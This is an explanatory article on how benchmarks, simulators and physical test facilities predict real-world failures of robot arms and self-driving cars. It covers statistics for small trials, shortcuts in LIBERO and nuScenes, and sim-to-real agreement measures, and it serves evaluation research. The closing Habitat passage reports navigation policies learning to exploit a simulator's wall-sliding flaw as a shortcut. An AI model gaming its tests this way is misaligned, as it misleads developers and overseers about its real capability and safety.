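# Test facilities and software benchmarks for embodied AI: how well they predict real-world failures

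## Kinds of test and what it means to predict a failure

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts through a physical machine, such as a robot arm, a delivery robot or a self-driving car. The machine's policy is the trained program that turns its sensor readings into actions. Many recent robots run a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Before such a machine works among people, its developers test it with software benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or recorded data that a computer runs and scores automatically, and with simulators, which compute how the world and the sensor readings would respond to the machine. They also use physical facilities such as laboratory rooms, fog chambers and test tracks. All of these stand in for ordinary use, and a good score matters only if the machine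 also performs well in ordinary use.

### Why a robot is harder to test than a program

A programmer repairing ordinary software can usually run the project's own tests after every change with little effort, and a small test tends to give the same result each time. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that the physical world comes with no such tests. Somebody first has to decide what counts as success. For example, an instruction to open a drawer doesn't specify how far. An automatic checker can also misjudge the result. One audit they cite found that a simulation benchmark counted a bottle knocked off the table as placed in a bin.

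After each attempt, a person usually has to return the objects to their starting positions. Contact, light and sensor noise also vary a little between attempts, so a single success shows only that the policy worked once. Li and colleagues report that a policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, but in 0 of 8 from the same starting positions after the laboratory was reorganised.

Tests also differ in whether they include feedback. In closed-loop testing, each action changes what the system sees next. For example, a robot arm that reaches two centimetres too far to the left sees a different picture a moment later and has to act on it. Open-loop testing means scoring a policy's actions against a recording, where the next frame is the same whatever the policy does.

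Open-loop scores can mislead in both directions. A policy that steers left around an obstacle scores badly if the recorded driver steered right, even if steering left was a good action. Errors that look harmless individually can also accumulate. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a VLA that engineers had sped up by reusing old results for most of each camera image. Checks on individual actions found no problem, but the success rate in closed-loop simulation fell from 100% to 68%.

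### The settings, from recordings to the street

The table runs roughly from the least realistic setting to the most. A rollout is one attempt at a task from start to finish.

| Setting | Under the tester's control | Missing | Rough cost of one trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Everything; the same recording every time | The effects of the system's own actions | A moment of computer time |
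| Simulator | Scene, weather, other road users, starting positions | Whatever the program models wrongly or not at all | Seconds to minutes of computer time |
| Real hardware fed simulated input | The simulated scene, plus the real computer, sensor or brake on the bench | Real surroundings, and every part of the machine not on the bench | Real time on a dedicated rig |
| Laboratory room | Objects, light, starting positions (approximately) | Strangers, unplanned clutter, months of wear | One to four minutes, resets included |
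| Climate or fog chamber | Temperature, rain, fog or light, often one at a time | Long distances, high speeds, traffic | Chamber time, including the wait for conditions to settle |
| Test track | Road layout, speeds, the paths of dummies and other cars | People who do not follow a script | A crew, a vehicle and targets that may need replacing |
| Supervised field trial | Route, hours, the moment a human takes over | What would have happened without the human | An operator's wages for every hour, and some risk to the public |
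| Field | Where and when the system runs at all | Repetition: no event happens twice in the same way | No separate test cost, but users and bystanders bear the failures |

The laboratory figure comes from robot arms working at tables. In *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with both simulated and real tasks, 180 physical trials took 202 minutes, including resets. In *ScaleEvals*, Sandhu, Sick and colleagues (2026) ran 14.8 rollouts an hour by hand, with four hours of human work per hundred rollouts. Automation can greatly reduce the human work. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a robot station that ran about 850 drawer-opening and drawer-closing rollouts in 24 hours with three human resets, where a person would have needed about 16 hours of work. Simulated trials usually cost less, though running the policy can be expensive. Li and colleagues cite an average of 27 dollars for one attempt at a simulated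 robot task by GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI.

One reason to test real hardware with a simulated scene (hardware-in-the-loop testing) is to check timing. Gao and colleagues recount physical trials of OpenVLA, a VLA whose developers had compressed it to save memory. The 8-bit version succeeded in 58.1% of 80 rollouts, against 71.3% for the 16-bit original. The developers blamed slower computation, which changed how the arm behaved from one moment to the next. A comparison with recorded actions doesn't measure timing, so it would have missed the delay.

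Staged tests are physical tests in conditions that the tester arranges, whether in a laboratory room, in a chamber or on a track. The tester can repeat the same conditions many times, for example by holding fog at one density and sending the same dummy across the same road twenty times, which real weather doesn't allow. However, staged tests cover only situations that someone thought of beforehand.

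In a supervised trial on public roads, the car meets situations that nobody has staged, but a trained operator sits ready to take control. After a takeover, the developer estimates what the car would have done if left alone, so part of the result is estimated rather than observed.

Even in the field, a car is meant to work only within its operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its developer intends it for. If heavy snow is outside that domain, a robotaxi that stays parked in it has not failed. A failure rate measured on dry city streets at low speed applies only to those conditions, so comparing the car with human drivers requires a human failure rate for the same conditions.

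### Rank, rate and kind

A test can predict three things about later use: which of two systems is better (rank), how often a system fails (rate) and how it fails (kind). A hypothetical robot shows how a test can predict one of these without predicting the others.

Suppose a robot arm loads cups into a rack in a canteen kitchen, and its makers have two versions of the policy, A and B. In the simulator, where all the cups are dry, A succeeds 90% of the time and B 75%. In the kitchen, a third of the cups are wet. Wet cups slip, so A succeeds with only 30% of them and B with 15%. Over 300 cups, 200 dry and 100 wet, A fails on 20 dry ones and 70 wet ones. Its real success rate is 70%, and B's is 55%.

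The simulator ranked the two correctly but overstated the success rate of both by 20 percentage points. It predicted the kind of failure behind the 20 dry cups that A mishandled, but not the kind behind the 70 that slid out of its grip. More than three quarters of A's failures were therefore of a kind the test did not include.

Subtracting 20 points from every simulated score corrects the rate in the first kitchen, but not in one where half the cups are wet and A drops to 60%. Rank is more reliable but can fail for the same reason. If B had been trained on wet cups and held 80% of them, it would have reached about 77% in the first kitchen and beaten A, while A still scored higher in simulation. A simulated ranking holds in the real world only when the conditions missing from the simulator hurt the competitors about equally.

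Different decisions require different predictions. A developer choosing between two versions needs to know only which ranks higher. Someone deciding how many staff should stand by needs the failure rate. An engineer designing a better gripper, or a rule that keeps wet cups away from the robot, needs to know what kind of failure to expect.

Sandhu and colleagues' results show a similar split between two physical tests of the same five policies. In the first, the arms worked continuously, without resets, on tasks that a vision-language model made up from whatever lay on the table. In the second, people reset the scene and graded a fixed set of tasks. Ranking the policies by average progress gave almost the same order in both tests, with only the last two swapped, but the success rates were far apart. The leading policy, DreamZero, completed 13.1% of its tasks in the first test and 31.6% in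 the second. Researchers usually measure agreement on rank with a correlation coefficient or a score that penalises pairs placed in the wrong order, and either can be high even when the success rates differ greatly.

### What a small trial can show

Evaluators have to rule out chance before blaming a test for a wrong prediction, especially because robots are often tested in only a few trials. If a robot succeeds in 7 of 10 rollouts, its true success rate could plausibly be 50% or 85%. A robot with a true rate of 50% would succeed at least 7 times about one time in six, and a robot with a true rate of 85% would succeed 7 times or fewer about equally often.

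A confidence interval puts this into numbers. It is a range computed from the data by a method that, over many repetitions of the whole trial, would capture the true rate in a stated share of cases, usually 95%. For *k* successes in *n* independent rollouts, the simple version takes the observed rate *p* = *k*/*n* and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

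This version breaks down when *n* is small or *p* is near 0 or 1. After 10 successes in 10 it gives a range of zero width, as if the robot could never fail. The Wilson interval behaves better:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on automated robot training, lists the confidence interval for every possible score out of ten. For 7 out of 10 it runs from 40% to 89%, and even for a perfect 10 the lower end is 72%.

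More rollouts narrow the range slowly, because its width shrinks with the square root of *n*. Near a 50% success rate, ten rollouts leave a margin of about 30 points either way and a hundred leave about 10, according to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark. Comparing two policies is harder. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of work on robot hands, cites a case with twenty rollouts per policy in which an 18-point lead still left more than a one-in-ten chance that the lower-scoring policy was actually better. Gao and colleagues calculate that telling a 60% policy from a 70% one takes about 356 rollouts of each, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real difference. At 14.8 rollouts an hour, testing both policies would take one robot 48 hours.

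The OpenVLA drop from 71.3% to 58.1% therefore looks less certain. With 80 rollouts for each figure, the standard error of the difference is about 7.5 points, so the 13-point drop is less than two standard errors. The developers' explanation may well be right, but the success counts alone are not enough to confirm it.

These intervals account only for chance. They assume that rollouts are independent and that conditions stay the same, and the reorganised laboratory, with its result of 0 out of 8, violates the second assumption. For claims about unfamiliar objects, the number of different objects also matters, because a hundred rollouts with the same two new cups are closer to a sample of two than to a sample of a hundred.

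### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Safety tests often end with no failures at all, and a short calculation shows how much reassurance that gives. Call the true chance of failure per trial *f*. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *f* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05$$

Take logarithms of both sides. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *f* the logarithm of 1 − *f* is close to −*f*. That leaves *nf* ≈ 3, or

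$$f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is familiar in medicine, where Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when someone reports a complication rate of zero (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*). They recommend it for *n* above 30, but it is usable a little below that.

For 20 rollouts without a failure, the rule gives a limit of 15% and the exact equation gives 13.9%, so a robot that has completed 20 out of 20 could still be failing about one time in seven. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 rollouts without a failure, or about 20 hours at the pace at which Sandhu and colleagues ran rollouts by hand. A single failure among those 300 would leave the limit above 1%.

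*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars, with a mile as the trial and a death as one kind of failure. Its benchmark was the 2013 American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher than the human one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

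That is the easier case because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculated that to estimate the fatality rate itself to within 20%, the fleet would have to record about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury are enough. Test driving can therefore provide evidence about injury rates much sooner than about fatality rates.

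Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their vehicles safe before release by driving alone. Fleets have since grown far beyond the Google fleet they considered, which had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) counted more than 220 million miles without a human driver through March 2026, and a later post on its blog gives 270 million, close to the RAND figure of 275 million. However, the RAND figure requires miles free of deaths, which a mileage total alone does not establish. The human benchmark also covers every kind of road and vehicle in the country, including motorcycles, while Waymo drives in selected cities. Waymo's miles also came largely from commercial service, after the decision that a test is supposed to inform. Developers who want evidence sooner can use importance sampling, which means staging dangerous situations far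 more often than they occur in traffic and then adjusting the calculation to account for the difference.

Robot arms seldom kill anyone, but they fail often, and the failures add up at a busy site. At a thousand runs a day, a 95% success rate means 50 failures a day, or about one every half hour around the clock. The research group Epoch AI reports a claimed success rate of 95% for a humanoid robot from the company Figure that sorted packages in an hour-long demonstration. Roboticists interviewed by the group put reliability above 99%, possibly at 99.9%, for robots that already pick items or unload boxes in working warehouses. At a thousand runs a day, that would mean fewer than ten failures, possibly just one.

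The laboratory figure is itself uncertain. If 95% came from 95 successes in 100 rollouts, the interval runs from 89% to 98%, so the site manager should be ready for roughly 20 to 110 failures a day, even if the warehouse is exactly like the laboratory. The manager also needs to know what kind of failures to expect before deciding whom to hire, because one person can pick up fifty parcels left on the belt, but clearing fifty jammed belts is a different job.

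## Two software benchmarks that can be passed without the skill: LIBERO and nuScenes

Software benchmarks are the cheapest tests of embodied AI, so developers run them most often. LIBERO is the most widely used one for robot arms, and recordings from the nuScenes dataset were long used similarly for self-driving cars. For each benchmark, researchers have built a system that plainly lacked the skill being tested but scored about as well as the best systems of its day.

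### How LIBERO works

LIBERO is a collection of simulated household tasks for one robot arm. *LIBERO* (2023) introduced it for research on lifelong learning, meaning how a robot carries knowledge from earlier tasks to later ones, and included a program that can generate unlimited new tasks. Most developers now use only 40 fixed tasks to test VLAs. These come in four suites of ten: Spatial (the same objects in different arrangements), Object (different objects), Goal (different things to do in one scene) and Long (tasks with several steps).

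In each rollout, the policy receives images from a fixed camera and a camera on the arm's wrist, the joint positions, and an instruction such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". The simulator then checks whether the object ended up in the right place. The test is closed-loop, so a clumsy reach affects the rest of the rollout. A full run is usually 50 rollouts per task, or 2,000 in all.

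Developers train the policy on demonstrations of the same 40 tasks that LIBERO uses for testing. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test repeats the training instructions, scenes, objects and goals, and changes only the starting positions, by amounts too small to see.

*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counted 79 papers with LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) ran six recent models on LIBERO three times each, and all six averaged between 96.52% and 98.10%, which leaves little room for improvement. Some models with adjacent scores differed by less than a single model's results varied from run to run.

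Small gaps like these make it hard to tell progress from luck. A significance test depends on whether two policies failed from the same starting positions, but most papers publish only an average. Jiang and colleagues therefore checked whether each claimed record would be a significant gain under every pattern of successes that fits the published averages. Only 19.8% of the LIBERO claims passed. The others may still be true, but the averages alone can't establish them.

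### Passing without reading the instruction

The same audit tested whether a policy could score well without the abilities that people usually infer from a high score. Jiang and colleagues built a deliberately small policy, which they call a probe. It has about 90 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 7 billion for OpenVLA. An image encoder called DINOv2 turns the camera images into a list of numbers, and a small network turns that list and the joint positions into arm movements. The probe has no component for processing language and was not pretrained on large robot datasets.

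The policy still needs an input that identifies the task. Because LIBERO's instructions come from a fixed public list, the researchers numbered the tasks. Each number has its own short list of values, called a task embedding. The values start out random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network. At test time the program looks up the values for, say, task 7 and feeds them in where a VLA would receive the sentence. These values don't come from a language model, so they hold no general knowledge about bottles or baskets. A number works as well as a sentence here because a LIBERO instruction only has to single out one of a few routines the policy has already been trained on.

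| Suite | Probe (0.09 billion parameters) | OpenVLA (7 billion) | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Object | 100.0% | 88.4% | 100.0% |
| Goal | 98.8% | 79.2% | 99.5% |
| Long | 92.4% | 53.7% | 98.8% |

The probe comes within one point of the best published result on three of the four suites. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers saved several versions during training and reported whichever did best on the test itself. Any entrant can do this because LIBERO has no separate validation set. With the last saved version, the average drops from 97.6% to 95.1%, still far above OpenVLA's 76.5%.

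Sendai, Matsushima and Iwasawa (2026), in *MINERVA*, went further and shrank a policy until its success rate dropped. The policy also uses task numbers, and its image encoder learned only from the LIBERO demonstrations. With 540,000 parameters it averaged 95.05% over 2,000 rollouts, 2.4 points below the reported score of π0.5, a 4.1-billion-parameter VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. The average fell to 88.6% at 240,000 parameters and 68.3% at 90,000. Success dropped first on the Long suite, where the 240,000-parameter version scored 73.0%, compared with 95.2% on Spatial, so LIBERO does measure some ability to carry out several steps in order.

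They also tested how much the model relied on the task number. They took a version with about a million parameters that scored 96.75% and, without changing the network, shuffled the numbers within each suite so that every task had another task's number. Success fell to 6.5%. When they gave every task the number of the first task in its suite, about one in ten rollouts succeeded on Spatial, Goal and Long, as one would expect if the arm performed the first task every time. More succeeded on Object, where the scenes differ enough to identify the task.

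Other experiments suggest that some large VLAs ignore their instructions too, though the results above don't prove it. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave blank instructions to OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained OpenVLA that scores 97.1% on LIBERO. Its success rate barely changed on the Object suite and fell much only on the Long suite. They then named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce where the training task had alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. Zhou and colleagues saw a policy make nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx". When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on the air where the bottle usually stood.

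### Moving the camera, the objects and the arm

Fei and colleagues turned LIBERO's 40 tasks into 10,030 variants by changing seven factors: the camera, the arm's starting position, the layout of objects, the wording of the instructions, the lighting, the background and the amount of image noise. They moved the camera up to twice as far away, shifted it around the scene or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. For layout, they added unfamiliar objects or moved the target. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the policies in their first experiments, which changed one factor at a time.

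| Policy | Standard LIBERO | Camera | Arm's start | Layout | Wording | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 34.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 61.0 | 79.6 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 | 73.0 |

Moving the camera lowers the success rate so much because the policy has learned to match arm movements to places in the picture, and after the move, the same place in the picture corresponds to a different place on the table. A wrist camera helps because it moves with the hand. Without one, OpenVLA-OFT had a success rate of only 16.8% under camera changes. The good results with reworded instructions are weak evidence that the policy follows instructions, because the same policy could still complete tasks when given none.

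*LIBERO-PRO* makes harsher changes. Zhou and colleagues found that policies that scored above 90% on the standard test fell to as little as 0.0%, especially when objects were moved or the task changed slightly. With moved objects on the Goal suite, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time, while OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded. The arms often reached for the spot where the object had been in training. Standard LIBERO can hardly produce this failure because the object is always near its training position.

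Newer models do better, though their weak points are much the same. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus overall, but 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with a changed layout. A model in *RoboSeed* (2026) scores 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without further training. Its lowest LIBERO-Plus score is 60.77%, when the arm's starting position changes. More varied training data also helps, but unevenly. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, its camera score rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its score for the arm's starting position rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

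Standard LIBERO scores did not put Wang and colleagues' six models in the same order as LIBERO-Plus did. Their LIBERO-Plus averages, excluding changes of wording, ranged from 70.69% to 85.31%. π0.5 did best despite having the lowest standard score, while Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest standard score but came fifth. The rank correlation between the two tests was −0.37, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. Standard scores had a higher rank correlation, 0.77, with a separate test of reworded instructions. Six models are too few for either figure to be statistically significant, but a developer who expects cameras to get knocked would have learned little from the LIBERO ranking.

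Jiang and colleagues object that these variants put the policy in situations outside its training data, so a drop in score may show only that the policy generalises poorly, not that it has been fitted to the test. (A later variant, *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), likewise measures each policy's change from its own standard score.) To separate poor generalisation from fitting to the test, Jiang and colleagues used CALVIN, another simulated benchmark. Its blocks start anywhere within a certain range during training but always in the same places in the official test. They drew new starting places from the training range and changed nothing else. The policy X-VLA then completed 3.14 out of five tasks on average, down from 4.17.

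On LIBERO itself, they drew fresh starting positions from the benchmark's own narrow range and ran 10,000 rollouts for each of three policies. The success rate changed by less than a percentage point. A LIBERO score is therefore a dependable estimate of how often a policy succeeds in LIBERO's own conditions, but a poor one once the camera has moved, even before a real arm and real friction are involved.

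### Planning scores on nuScenes

The driving case is older. nuScenes contains about 1,000 recorded scenes, mostly from Boston and Singapore, with camera images, laser scans and the car's own motion data. In the planning test, a program receives the recording up to some moment and outputs where the car should be over the next three seconds. The main score, the L2 error, is the straight-line distance between a planned position and the position the human driver actually reached:

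$$\text{L2} = \sqrt{(\hat{x}-x)^2 + (\hat{y}-y)^2}$$

Here $(\hat{x}, \hat{y})$ is the planned position and $(x, y)$ is the recorded one, and the score is an average over many moments. This open-loop test also has a second score, the collision rate, which counts how often the planned path would run into the recorded position of a vehicle or pedestrian.

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, tested a planner that used no camera or laser data. Its input was 21 numbers: the car's position and heading at four past moments, its current velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. A small three-layer network turned these into six future positions. Its average error was 0.29 metres, against 0.37 for VAD-Base and 1.03 for UniAD, two well-known planners that use cameras. VAD-Base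 had a lower collision rate, 0.14% against 0.19%, but the difference was two or three cases out of 4,819.

A planner that can't see the road could do this for several reasons. The first is plain physics. A car at 10 metres per second that keeps its speed will be 30 metres further on in three seconds, and a planner that also knows the acceleration *a* can use

$$\text{distance} = vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

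If it misjudges the acceleration by 0.1 metres per second squared, it will be off by only 45 centimetres after three seconds.

The recordings also contain mostly easy driving. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) classed 73.9% of the data as driving straight ahead. A rule that continued straight at the current speed had a lower average error (0.83 metres) than a version of UniAD that had cameras but no information about the car's own motion.

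The turn command reveals part of the answer because it is derived from the path the planner is supposed to predict. Following common practice, Zhai and colleagues set it to "left" whenever the recorded car ended up more than two metres to the left within the next three seconds. Including the command lowered the error from 0.35 to 0.29 metres.

Finally, the motion data contains the human driver's reactions. If the driver starts to brake for a pedestrian, the deceleration soon appears in the planner's input, and a planner that merely continues it will seem to have noticed the pedestrian. Li, Yu and colleagues removed the past path from the input because a human driver had produced it. With only the current motion and the command, the blind planner still averaged 0.35 metres in their evaluation, level with the best camera-based planners.

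They also found that a planner may make little use of its cameras. When they fed VAD-Base blank images, its ability to detect objects fell to zero, but its planning error (L2) rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres, and its collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%. Halving the speed reading while leaving the images intact raised the L2 error to 3.19 metres. A ranking by L2 error thus depended heavily on how each planner used the car's own motion data.

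### From a small error to an unsafe drive

Zhai and colleagues called their planner an "impractical toy". If it drove the car, no human driver would brake for the pedestrian, so the planner would have no deceleration to continue and the car would keep its speed.

Even a planner that sees the road can have a small open-loop error and drive badly. For example, a planner might always steer too far right, drifting 10 centimetres every second. On recordings, each three-second test starts from the human driver's position, so the error never exceeds 30 centimetres. On a road, each plan starts from wherever the last one left the car. Without correction, the car is two metres off after 20 seconds, possibly on the pavement and facing a view that rarely occurs in recordings of competent drivers.

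The L2 score also treats errors in all directions alike. Being one metre too far forward in an empty lane counts the same as being one metre sideways into a cyclist. The collision rate should catch the second error, but it also reports false collisions. Zhai and colleagues found that, with the usual grid of half-metre squares, it flagged about 2% of the human drivers' real paths as collisions, though none of those cars had hit anything.

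The usual nuScenes collision score also left out the edge of the road. Li, Yu and colleagues added a check for planned paths that cross the kerb, and found that the blind planner's paths did so in 2.93% of cases, compared with 1.59% for UniAD with the same motion data. UniAD has an optional last step that bends the planned path away from other road users. In a test, this step cut the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51%, but it also raised the rate of kerb crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%, which the usual score would have missed.

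*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no correlation between L2 errors and driving scores in CARLA, a closed-loop simulator, across seven driving methods. With so few methods, the comparison could have missed a weak relationship. But the result fits the mechanism, and *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends treating open-loop scores only as auxiliary indicators.

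### NAVSIM and pseudo-simulation

Closed-loop simulation takes a lot of computing power, and its artificial images differ from real ones. *NAVSIM* (2024) is a compromise that keeps the real recordings. It moves a simulated car along the planned path for a few seconds while the other road users follow their recorded paths, then checks for collisions and measures progress. A planner therefore no longer loses points merely for choosing a different safe path from the human driver's.

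The NAVSIM researchers compared this score and an older open-loop score with closed-loop results for five types of planner. The new score matched the closed-loop results more closely, both in how it ranked the planners and in how far apart it placed them. Agreement rose further when they shortened the closed-loop drives from 15 seconds to 4, about the length of the plans. This is a reason for caution, because the score predicts the next few seconds better than a longer drive in which mistakes add up.

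The first version of NAVSIM still starts every test from the human driver's recorded position. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the basis of the second version, adds artificial views from nearby positions off the recorded path. These test whether a planner can recover from places the human never drove to, such as two metres to the right of the path. The second version also adds scores for obeying traffic lights, keeping to the lane and driving in the right direction.

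*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* independently compared scores from the first version of NAVSIM with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA with 220 routes. Methods with higher NAVSIM scores tended to drive better on Bench2Drive, but some pairs ranked in the opposite order, which the study attributes to the trade-off between safety and progress. For instance, a planner that hangs back will avoid some collisions but also get less far. All of these comparisons check the scores against another simulator, so they can't show how well any of the scores predicts driving on a real road.

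### In defence of benchmarks

Jiang and colleagues tried their probe on three other software benchmarks and found no shortcut like the one in LIBERO. On RoboTwin 2.0, where two arms work among varied objects and backgrounds, the probe scored about 60% against a best published result of about 96%. On RoboCasa, a set of kitchen tasks, it scored 18.8% against 79.2%. On SimplerEnv, the researchers gave it the instruction because the training data has no short list of sentences to number, but it still scored 0.0% against 97.9%.

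SimplerEnv does have another weakness. Entrants normally train on recordings of a real robot, so a high score in the simulator looks like evidence that the policy can cope with unfamiliar surroundings. However, the rules don't restrict the training data. Jiang and colleagues recorded scripted demonstrations in the simulator itself, with objects within millimetres of the official test positions, and trained one small policy for each of the four tasks. Together these succeeded in 91 of 96 rollouts, one fewer than X-VLA, a model about 40 times the size of each. (Whether SimplerEnv predicts results on real arms is a separate matter.)

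A policy that scores high may still have the skill. Jiang and colleagues compare LIBERO to a written driving test that a person can pass by memorising the answer key. Passing such a test isn't evidence that someone can drive, but many people who pass are good drivers. Jiang and colleagues consider all the benchmarks in their audit useful for finding bugs and for comparing a policy with its own earlier versions.

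Memorising is good enough for some uses. Sendai and colleagues argue that a robot with a fixed list of jobs doesn't need to generalise broadly, and their smallest successful policy makes each decision in under 10 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop processor. They have not yet tried it on a real arm. It scored 1.1% on LIBERO-Plus under changed lighting, so a robot using it would probably need constant lighting.

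Newer benchmarks try to close these loopholes. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tests policies for a cheap 3D-printed arm on simulated objects that were not in their training data, and keeps 37 of the objects private so that nobody can prepare for them. Every learned policy is trained on the same demonstrations with the same amount of computing. The best score about 61%, but none exceeds 17% on tasks where the arm has to rotate an object to fit it into a tight space.

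## Simulators that stand in for a real robot arm

LIBERO doesn't copy a real table, so its success rates need not match those of a real arm. Other simulators have a real counterpart. Some are digital twins, whose builders matched the arm, cameras, objects and surroundings to one particular real setup. To validate such a simulator, researchers run several policies both in it and on the real robot, then compare the success rates. Roboticists call the difference between a system's behaviour in the simulator and on the machine the sim-to-real gap.

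Comparing a simulator's results with the real robot's requires real rollouts, which the simulator was supposed to reduce. The comparison is worthwhile only if the agreement also holds for policies and tasks that nobody has yet tried on the robot.

### Three measures of agreement

The most common measure is the Pearson correlation. Call the real success rate of policy *i* $x_i$ and its simulated rate $y_i$, and write $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ for the averages over all *N* policies:

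$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The result is 1 if the pairs of rates lie on any rising straight line, so a simulator that halves every success rate still gets a perfect score.

In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) describe a program that builds a digital twin of a scene from a single video. In one task, the arm has to put a bowl on a plate and then a cup in the bowl. They ran three VLAs on this task, each 25 times on the real robot and 25 times in the twin.

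| Policy | Real (%) | Simulated (%) | Real minus average | Simulated minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100 | 34 | 20 | 1.3 | 27 |
| π0.5 | 100 | 64 | 20 | 31.3 | 627 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40 | 0 | −40 | −32.7 | 1,307 |

The products add up to about 1,960. The squared differences add up to 2,400 for the real rates and 2,051 for the simulated ones, so

$$r = \frac{1960}{\sqrt{2400 \times 2051}} \approx 0.88$$

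That is a high correlation, although the simulated rates are 66, 36 and 40 percentage points too low.

The Spearman correlation, written ρ, applies the same formula to ranks instead of rates. Without ties it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a policy's two ranks. In the dish task, π0 and π0.5 tie for first place on the robot, so each gets rank 1.5, and ρ comes to 0.87.

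Spearman treats all swaps alike, even if the two policies are almost equally good. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) weights each swap by how much it matters on the robot:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j \; |x_i-x_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(y_i<y_j) \neq (x_i<x_j)\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if two policies rank in a different order in the simulator than on the robot, and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest gap in real rates among the misordered pairs, then averages these gaps over the policies. In the dish task, π0.5 scores higher than π0 in the simulator, but their real rates are equal, so the ranking error adds nothing to MMRV, which is 0.

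Ranawaka and colleagues also tested PolaRiS, a rival system for building twins, and its simulated results matched real ones much less well on a task of placing a cup in a bowl. Of the five policies, GR00T N1.6 had the highest success rate in simulation (76%) but the lowest on the real robot (68%), so someone choosing by PolaRiS score would have picked the worst policy. MMRV is calculated by finding, for each policy, the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averaging those differences. π0.5 never failed on the robot but succeeded only 36% of the time in PolaRiS, and its largest difference was 32 points, with GR00T N1.6. The largest differences for the five policies were 20, 32, 32, 24 and 32 points, which gives an MMRV of 0.28.

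A simulator can easily score well on all three measures by luck when there are few policies. Three policies can finish in only six orders, so a random ranking is right one time in six. Five policies can finish in 120 orders, 14 of which give a ρ of 0.7 or more, so a random ranking would score that well about 12% of the time.

### Habitat and SIMPLER

In an early validation using a wheeled robot, *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) recreated a scanned laboratory in the Habitat simulator and tested nine navigation policies on the same destinations in both. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. Habitat let robots slide along walls they touched, where a real robot would get stuck, and the policies had learned in training to use sliding as a shortcut. After the researchers turned sliding off and tuned other settings, the correlation rose to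 0.84.

No simulated test could have exposed the problem, because the simulator counted the sliding runs as successes. Training also made the problem worse, since a harmless flaw in the simulated physics becomes serious once thousands of practice runs have rewarded a policy for using it.

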